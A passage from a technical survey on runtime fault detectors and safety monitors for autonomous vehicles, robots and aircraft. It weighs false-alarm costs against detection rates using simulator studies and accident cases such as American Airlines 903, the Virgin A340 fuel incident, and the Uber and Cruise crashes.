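Guerin and colleagues tested how such counts relate to accidents in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and a neural network controlled the emergency brake. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. They did 53 runs with image faults such as smoke, rain and sun glare.

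The monitor looked good on individual frames, catching about three-quarters of the network's errors and wrongly rejecting only 6.5% of all frames. But about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only about half of those accidents. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%.

Both results have simple explanations. Many perception errors are harmless, so catching them prevents no accidents. False alarms on 6.5% of frames amount to about one every 15 frames, and a single alarm was enough to end a 220-frame run. The experiment is old and its monitor was crude, but newer monitors can fail in the same way.

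False alarms can even make a system less safe. In another test, Guerin and colleagues used a monitor to reject dangerous emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. If the monitor rejected a good site, the drone might have no other safe place to land.

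### Monitors for learned driving systems

Many monitors for end-to-end driving systems read the planner's internal features, on the theory that these features contain signs of difficulty that are missing from its output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether those features help by training monitors to predict when the VAD planner would produce a path that averaged more than two metres from the recorded one. A monitor that used internal features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it.

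Advani and colleagues found the same pattern for a network that maps lanes, with an AUROC of 0.780 from internal features and 0.825 from the predicted lanes. Monitors that measured only how unusual the internal features were reached at most 0.729. The first comparison might have been circular because the planner's error depends partly on its planned path, so they repeated it for other failures, such as coming too close to other road users or touching the road boundary. Internal features again added nothing measurable.

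This is useful for anyone who wants a separate detector, because the detector may not need access to the main system's internals. But the monitors may mostly have learned which situations are difficult, such as sharp turns, rather than which paths are wrong. All of these tests used recorded drives, so they don't show whether an alarm would have prevented a collision.

Vision-language models can serve as a different kind of monitor because they use general knowledge about scenes that nobody wrote into the driving software. Marques and colleagues drew each planned path on a front-camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. They counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in CARLA caused a collision. They tested the monitor on 15,321 frames from scenarios they had not used to set it up.

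Without calibration, a model called Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe frames. Marques and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on its internal features and set conformal thresholds, giving more weight to similar scenes. The resulting monitor flagged 89.6% of unsafe frames, but also 51.8% of safe ones. For a second model, Cosmos, detection rose from 39.1% to 88.4%, with false alarms on 44.5% of safe frames. Both detection rates are close to the 90% target, although they acknowledge that their data may not satisfy the exchangeability assumption.

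The calibrated Qwen monitor raised about three false alarms for every correct one in a test where 16% of frames were unsafe. Unsafe frames are far rarer in ordinary driving, so the ratio there would probably be much worse. The calibration worked as intended, but the underlying model could not separate safe from unsafe paths well enough for the monitor to be used as an emergency brake.

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses language models to make this check. Their F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.56 and 0.62 when they received only the path's coordinates. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lanes. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe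 paths agreed perfectly with their reasoning.

Large vision-language monitors are also slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that they typically run about once a second. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres between checks, and the earlier braking example allowed 0.75 seconds in total for detection. A monitor this slow could still recognise that fog is forming or that the road ahead is closed.

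A faster method compares an image directly with short text descriptions of hazards. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports that descriptions of specific kinds of hazard cause fewer false alarms than the single word "hazard". The method works best when the hazard changes the whole scene, as poor visibility does, but its output is not yet stable enough from frame to frame.

### A 1% false-alarm rate means 360 alarms an hour

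At ten decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If the main system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, there are 3.6 million false alarms for each dangerous failure.

The harm from those alarms depends on how the system responds to them. In the earlier example, an unnecessary emergency stop did a thousandth of the harm of a missed failure. Even a detector that caught every failure would therefore do more harm than good if it caused more than 1,000 unnecessary stops per failure, or one every ten hours. That limit is one false alarm in 360,000 decisions, or about 0.0003%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the unnecessary stops would do 3,600 times as much harm as the failures the detector prevented.

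Developers can reduce unnecessary stops by making the car stop only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent and each has a 1% chance, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, and the car would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Requiring five in a row would reduce this to about once every 280,000 hours.

The filter also delays real alarms. Waiting for three consecutive alarms adds at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels three metres. Waiting for five adds at least 0.4 seconds, more than half of the 0.75-second budget, and the car travels six metres. If the detector recognises a real danger in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the first three frames all produce an alarm only 73% of the time, and the first five only 59%. If any of these frames fails to produce an alarm, the count has to start again.

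*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, defines the detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold. Like a longer filter, a higher threshold therefore reduces false alarms but can delay or prevent detection.

The calculation for three in a row also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a reflection on a wet road may last for seconds. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but after each false alarm there is a 90% chance that the next frame also produces one. The 360 alarms an hour then come in about 36 bursts, averaging ten frames each. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the filter still stops the car 29 times an hour, about 800 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. A developer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

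### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm is useful only if the response improves the outcome. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They saved the complete state of the robot and its software throughout each attempt, then restored these states and tried different responses. They ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 attempts, 262 of which had failed.

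One model failed 66 times in the main test. Only 14 of those failures had a saved moment from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. A fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the robot paused, released the object if necessary and pulled back, raised the number of recoverable failures to 34. Neither response was good enough for the other 32, however early the alarm came. In some other conditions, the manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

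The researchers also calculated whether it was worth stopping the robot and starting again after each alarm. They measured cost in resets and set the time for a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. The highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor still saves time is

f = p/(1 − p) × d × s/c

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, s is the time saved by stopping a failed attempt early, and c is the time lost by interrupting a successful one. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. It caught 88% of failures, and each correct alarm saved 87 steps on average, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again and complete another attempt. One false alarm cancelled the time saved by about 14 correct ones. With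 13.7% of attempts failing, the monitor would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the start would need a false alarm rate no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, so the developers' target of 5% was too high. Another monitor, also set to 5%, raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts when the researchers tested it on new tasks.

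Standard measures of detection and timing did little to reveal this. The real monitors scored better on those measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 tests of cost showed a monitor to be better than never intervening. One reason is that every failure was a timeout after 220 steps, so failed attempts were longer than successful ones, and a score that only counted steps separated them perfectly. On one set of tasks, stopping every attempt at step 168 cost less than using the progress monitor.

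These costs include time but not injuries. If a failure could hurt someone, preventing it would justify many more false alarms. Monitors were also more useful when failures were common. One kind of monitor reduced the cost in three of six tests with deliberately weakened models. A driverless car's failures are much more harmful than the robot's, but also much rarer.

### Failures that nobody put in the test set

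Developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate from ordinary driving, which is plentiful, but they have no representative sample of unknown hazards from which to measure its detection rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that test data can show which of two detectors performs better on those data, but not the absolute detection rate for unfamiliar inputs.

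The same paper notes that an explicit check can be an exception. If half of all operation outside the intended conditions happens because a car approved for Germany has left the country, and a location check catches 99% of those cases, then the check catches at least 49.5% of the total. The 99% is fairly easy to support with evidence, but the one-half figure still depends on someone's estimate of all the other ways the car could end up outside its intended conditions.

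The recent experiments all test monitors only on situations that someone thought of in advance. Marques and colleagues held back some scenarios for testing, but these came from the same three families as the rest: hard braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls. Setting up the monitor with two families and testing it on the third would be a harder test, although it would still have this limitation.

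Developers can also search for new failures in simulation. *EvoEye* (2026) repeatedly looks for scenarios that a driving monitor misjudges and uses them to improve the monitor. *EvoEye* warns that searching only near known errors may miss other weaknesses, so the search also has to explore different scenarios. The search is still limited to what the simulator can represent.

The runway experiment shows how much the choice of test can matter. Under medium defocus blur, the image monitor caught all 421 errors per 1,000 images. Under blur that imitates frosted glass, it caught only 60 of 386. A developer who had tested only defocus blur would have had no reason to suspect that the monitor would miss most errors under the other kind.

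## What accident reports and service records show

Accidents, unlike tests, can involve failures that nobody foresaw. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what each computer did from second to second. Their reports explain how a detector failed but not how often detectors fail, because nobody investigates the flights and drives on which the detector worked. Service records cover many vehicles over years, so analysts can calculate failure rates from them, but they seldom include dangers that passed unnoticed.

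### Flight 903: real motion that looked like bad data

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami levelled off at 16,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds, by the captain's estimate. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

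*Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, explains why the displays in a stalled A300 stopped showing accurate data. The computers that drew the displays also checked their input for unreliable data. If a value such as the roll angle changed faster than a preset limit, the computer reset itself, ran a self-test for several seconds and showed only a white diagonal line. The limit for roll was 40 degrees a second, and the aircraft really was rolling faster than that.

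The detector did not meet the condition that false alarms must be tolerable. Its alarm was most likely to go off during a violent roll, when the pilots most needed the displays. A screen that goes blank for two seconds is a nuisance in level flight, but an aircraft rolling at 40 degrees a second turns through 80 to 120 degrees in the time the screens were blank. An engineer who used the average harm of a blank screen in the risk formula for false alarms, instead of the worst case, would have badly underestimated the risk from this alarm.

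The pilots still had standby instruments, and the blank screens did not cause the stall. The NTSB (1997) found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use proper recovery techniques. Both pilots said that the autothrottle was engaged and holding 210 knots, but it was off, and the aircraft had slowed to about 170. The only signs of the disconnection were an amber legend and three unlit green bars. On several other airliners, a flashing message or a sound continued until the pilots acknowledged the disconnection. The A300 therefore had one alarm that removed valid information, and another indication that was too inconspicuous to alert the pilots that they had control of the engines.

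The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset. In the meantime, it wanted airlines to warn their pilots, because American's manual explained the diagonal line as a computer failure without mentioning that a fast roll could cause it. Airbus said it had never before received a report of a reset during an upset. Airliners very rarely roll that fast, so the limit had hardly ever been tested in service, which makes the lack of earlier reports less reassuring.

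### The A340 that ignored its backup warning

On 8 February 2005, an engine on a Virgin Atlantic A340, registration G-VATL, ran down over the Netherlands because the tank that fed it was empty. The other tanks still held almost 27 tonnes of fuel. A second engine began to lose power a few minutes later and recovered when the commander opened the valves that connect the tanks. The aircraft landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

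*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a failure in the aircraft's fuel management. Two computers managed the fuel. The one in charge moved fuel into the tanks that fed the engines, and the other was supposed to take over if it became the healthier of the two. About three hours after take-off, the computer in charge lost the ability both to operate the valves and to send warnings. The other did not take over, probably because an earlier fault had left it with a lower health score. The investigators could not identify that fault.

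The pilots should then have received a series of warnings as the fuel in the first engine's tank ran down:

| Time (UTC) | Fuel left in the tank | Warning that should have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | No transfer from the centre tank |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | No transfer from the centre tank (repeated) |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | No transfer from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | No transfer from the outer tanks |
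| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel level |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | (the engine ran down) |

None of them appeared, because all of them had to come from the computer that could no longer send anything.

The aircraft also had an independent low-fuel signal, which a separate unit triggered at a level between 704 and 840 kg. The tank was losing about 1,000 kg every half-hour, so this signal would have given the pilots 21 to 25 minutes to act. But the flight warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and at least one of them still counted as working. The backup signal therefore depended on the status of the computers it was backing up. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the level more accurately.

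Another safeguard was also faulty. Each fuel computer contained a separate processor that calculated the fuel level with a different algorithm. If the computer failed to send a necessary low-fuel warning, this processor was meant to shut it down and hand control to the other computer. A programming error in that version of the software prevented this, though the error had no effect on an ordinary flight.

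The failure was also hard to see. The display showed fuel quantities in green by default and turned a low quantity amber only on a command from the computer in charge. The pilots opened the fuel page six times during the night, never for much more than 12 seconds, and recalled seeing no amber. After they started transferring fuel manually, the arrows that normally indicate a transfer did not appear, so they doubted that the transfer was working.

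The crew had received one warning, shortly after take-off, that a fuel computer had failed. But crews on this type of aircraft could expect that message on about half their flights, usually because two internal clocks had drifted apart. The standard response was to reset a circuit breaker. On this flight the reset did not work, and the crew carried on without much concern. The AAIB found that such faults had become so routine that crews effectively disregarded them.

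Three conditions therefore failed. The detector had a hidden fault, a shared dependence disabled the backup, and frequent alarms had led pilots to ignore the one that mattered.

Littlewood and Rushby also conclude that a monitor should check how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for a low level. This would give a much earlier alarm, but the A340 already had a similar warning, meant to appear when the engine's tank was short of fuel and the centre tank was not. That warning was due at 19:41, almost eight hours before the engine ran down, but it could reach the cockpit only through the computer that had failed. The AAIB therefore recommended that the separate low-fuel signal should always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the fuel computers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) later covered modifications to both the fuel control system and the flight warning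 computer.

### The Uber crash: 5.6 seconds without an alarm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and one human operator. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, according to the NTSB's final report. The car hit her at 39 mph.

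The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and finally changed the label to bicycle, unknown object and bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was walking across the road, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because the design did so only for pedestrians at crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard but had left it out of the software's requirements.

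The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But an object's label alternating between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times in about a second is a sign of a perception problem. A separate check for consistency over time might have raised an alarm with more than two seconds left. It might also have raised many false alarms, but nobody has published how often the labels of harmless objects flickered in the same way.

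The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if the maximum braking the software allowed could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because the design did not include hard braking merely to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

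The recorded speeds give a rough idea of what each restriction cost. At the start of the emergency the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 m/s. To stop in that distance, it had to brake at

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, but the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If the car had begun braking immediately under both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² each second. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These impact speeds don't account for any lag in the brakes.

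The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between their braking commands. Any car with two driving stacks, such as NVIDIA's design for Mercedes-Benz, needs such a rule. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but an independent closed-track test, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

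That left the operator as both detector and fallback. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A person who watches an automated system needs checking as much as an electronic monitor does, because lapses of attention go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

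Most of the six conditions failed in this crash, but a major cause was Uber's fear of false alarms, which led the company to weaken the response to every alarm, including the real ones. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

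### The Cruise crash: a safe stop that became dangerous

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then set off again with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieces together a timeline from their reports.

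The pedestrian had crossed the robotaxi's lane a few seconds earlier. While she was in the lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before the vehicle arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A detector that enforced this rule would have flagged a violation more than seven seconds before the crash.

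She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's predictions for her and for the car approaching her were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users, which was a gap in its requirements. An attentive driver who sees someone about to be hit in the next lane may well brake.

The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21 feet ahead. Immediate braking would have avoided contact. The command to brake came about half a second after she entered the lane, when the software was no longer tracking her reliably as a pedestrian. The trigger was an object in the space ahead that might have been a vulnerable road user. This gives some support to crude obstacle checks that do not depend on classification, although this one acted too late to prevent the collision.

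The robotaxi's worst decision came after the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar, and the collision detector wrongly registered a side impact. The robotaxi stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

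Another misdiagnosis ended the manoeuvre. One wheel was spinning against the pedestrian, and the difference in wheel speeds triggered a diagnostic for a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the investigation report as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was A Big Enough Deal To Fix The Cars*. The car went into a degraded mode and stopped, when it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. As on Flight 903, a monitor classified a real physical event as a sensor fault, but this time the response happened to help.

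The main requirement that failed was that a safe fallback must exist wherever an alarm may occur. The robotaxi had already stopped when it began to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape but terrible with a person under the car, so choosing the right fallback depended on knowing what the car had hit. Koopman notes that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

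Remote staff could have prevented a Cruise robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision, and they connected within five seconds. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise issued a recall in November 2023 and, according to NHTSA, described the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over when it should stay where it was.

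Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Uber's system had reported none either, and the check on Flight 903 worked as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail because components that all meet their requirements interact unexpectedly. These accidents fit that description, but they are a biased sample. If monitors already catch most broken sensors and crashed programs, the remaining accidents will mostly involve gaps in requirements and misread situations, even if ordinary faults are far more common.

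### What an uneventful record leaves out

Before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip had been an independent test of the same software, that record would show with 95% confidence that the fatal crash rate was at most about one in 17,000 trips. The software was changing throughout, so the evidence was weaker than that. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, from September 2016 onwards. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. Someone reading that list would probably have worried about other drivers rather than pedestrians crossing between junctions.

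Operators had occasionally met such pedestrians. But if the software lost track of one who still crossed safely, there was no crash to list. A company can look for these cases by replaying its recordings with a better perception system, though it will still miss whatever both systems fail to recognise.

A low crash rate, such as Waymo's, is good evidence of how safely the whole car drove, but it doesn't show whether the main system rarely made mistakes or the detector caught many of them. Finding out requires recording each alarm and working out what would have happened without it.

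### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16, in service with the US Air Force since 2014, comes closest to providing such a record. The pilot is in effect the main system, and the avoidance system protects pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn or do not realise that they are flying towards the ground.

The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path no longer clears the terrain by a set margin, the computer rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot gets control back once the danger is over.

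Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. If the pull-up gives it a net upward acceleration of 4 g, it follows an arc with a radius of about 200² / (4 × 9.8), or 1,020 metres, and loses about 140 metres of height before it levels out. If it first takes a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 100 metres, for a total of 240. Starting the recovery 1.5 seconds earlier would raise the trigger height to about 390 metres. The extra height makes the recovery safer but also makes it interfere more often with deliberate low flying.

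The designers kept nuisance activations low by making the system act late, in line with the 1.5-second limit from the 1995 test flights. This leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position, so the system needs accurate data as well as a good rule.

By spring 2019, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System had saved seven F-16s and eight pilots, and the count has risen since. Investigators can check a claimed save fairly easily by extending the aircraft's recorded path from before the recovery to see whether it would have reached the ground. A missed detection usually leaves wreckage. Investigators can therefore identify both successes and failures, which is seldom possible with near misses on a road.

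The record is strong evidence that a detector with a simple fallback can work in service when the hazard suits it. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and there is usually empty sky above it to escape into. The detector can recognise a mountain without a neural network. A car has to detect moving obstacles that aren't on any map, and it may have no empty space to escape into. A count of saves also leaves out dangers the system was never built to detect, such as mid-air collisions.

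### Disengagement reports

For years, California has required companies that test autonomous cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, in which the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. The reports also list who or what began each one. The share begun by the system would measure the detector's coverage only if the system began a disengagement for every problem it detected and the driver caught every problem it missed.

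Disengagement counts can give a misleading estimate of a fault detector's coverage. In an invented example, a company reports 1,000 disengagements, of which the system began 300, so coverage appears to be 30%. Engineers then replay the recordings and find that 200 of the system's 300 alarms were false, and that the car would have been safe in 600 of the 700 cases in which the driver took over. That leaves 200 real dangers, of which the system caught 100, or 50%. But if neither the system nor the driver noticed another 200 dangers, true coverage is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

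The timing of interventions also distorts these figures. A careful driver may intervene a second before the detector would have raised the alarm, and the report then counts the danger as one the detector missed. If a company tells its drivers to be more cautious, the system's share falls even though the detector hasn't changed. The share also depends on how companies decide which interventions were necessary for safety.

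A large change in one company's share might still be worth investigating, particularly after a software update. Comparisons between companies are much less useful, because their roads, drivers and reporting habits differ. The reports also cover only testing and exclude commercial driverless trips, where no driver can back up the detector.

### When a whole fleet stops

A robotaxi that stops when it is unsure avoids many collisions, but it can also block the road. Koopman reports that Cruise's cars had caused tension in San Francisco well before the October crash, especially by obstructing emergency crews and adding to congestion. That kind of pressure gives a company a reason to make its cars pull out of traffic quickly, and pulling over caused the harm in October.

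On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions around the city, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars stayed stopped in the road until staff responded.

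Waiting for a person would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. This remedy works well for one car after a rare collision, but much less well when a single event makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a small shortage of remote workers can stop much of a fleet. Suppose 500 cars are on the road, each reaches a dark junction every five minutes, and one crossing in ten needs a confirmation that takes a remote worker 30 seconds. The fleet then makes ten requests a minute, which is exactly enough work for five people. If only four are on duty, they can answer eight requests a minute and a queue forms. It stops growing when about 100 cars, a fifth of the fleet, are waiting, because waiting cars make no new requests. Each of those cars blocks its lane for about 12 minutes.

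An estimate based on ordinary days would miss the effect of many cars stopping at once. If each car in a fleet of 500 stops once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, one car stops every two hours on average, and a tow truck or a remote worker can deal with it. During a power cut, the stops have a shared cause, and the disruption grows faster than the number of stopped cars because a queue behind one robotaxi can trap another robotaxi, a bus or an ambulance. A lost mobile network or a faulty software update would have the same effect.

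Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests, but it also moves some decisions from people back to the main system. The company therefore needs evidence that the cars make those decisions well, but most of the relevant experience comes from a few unusual days.
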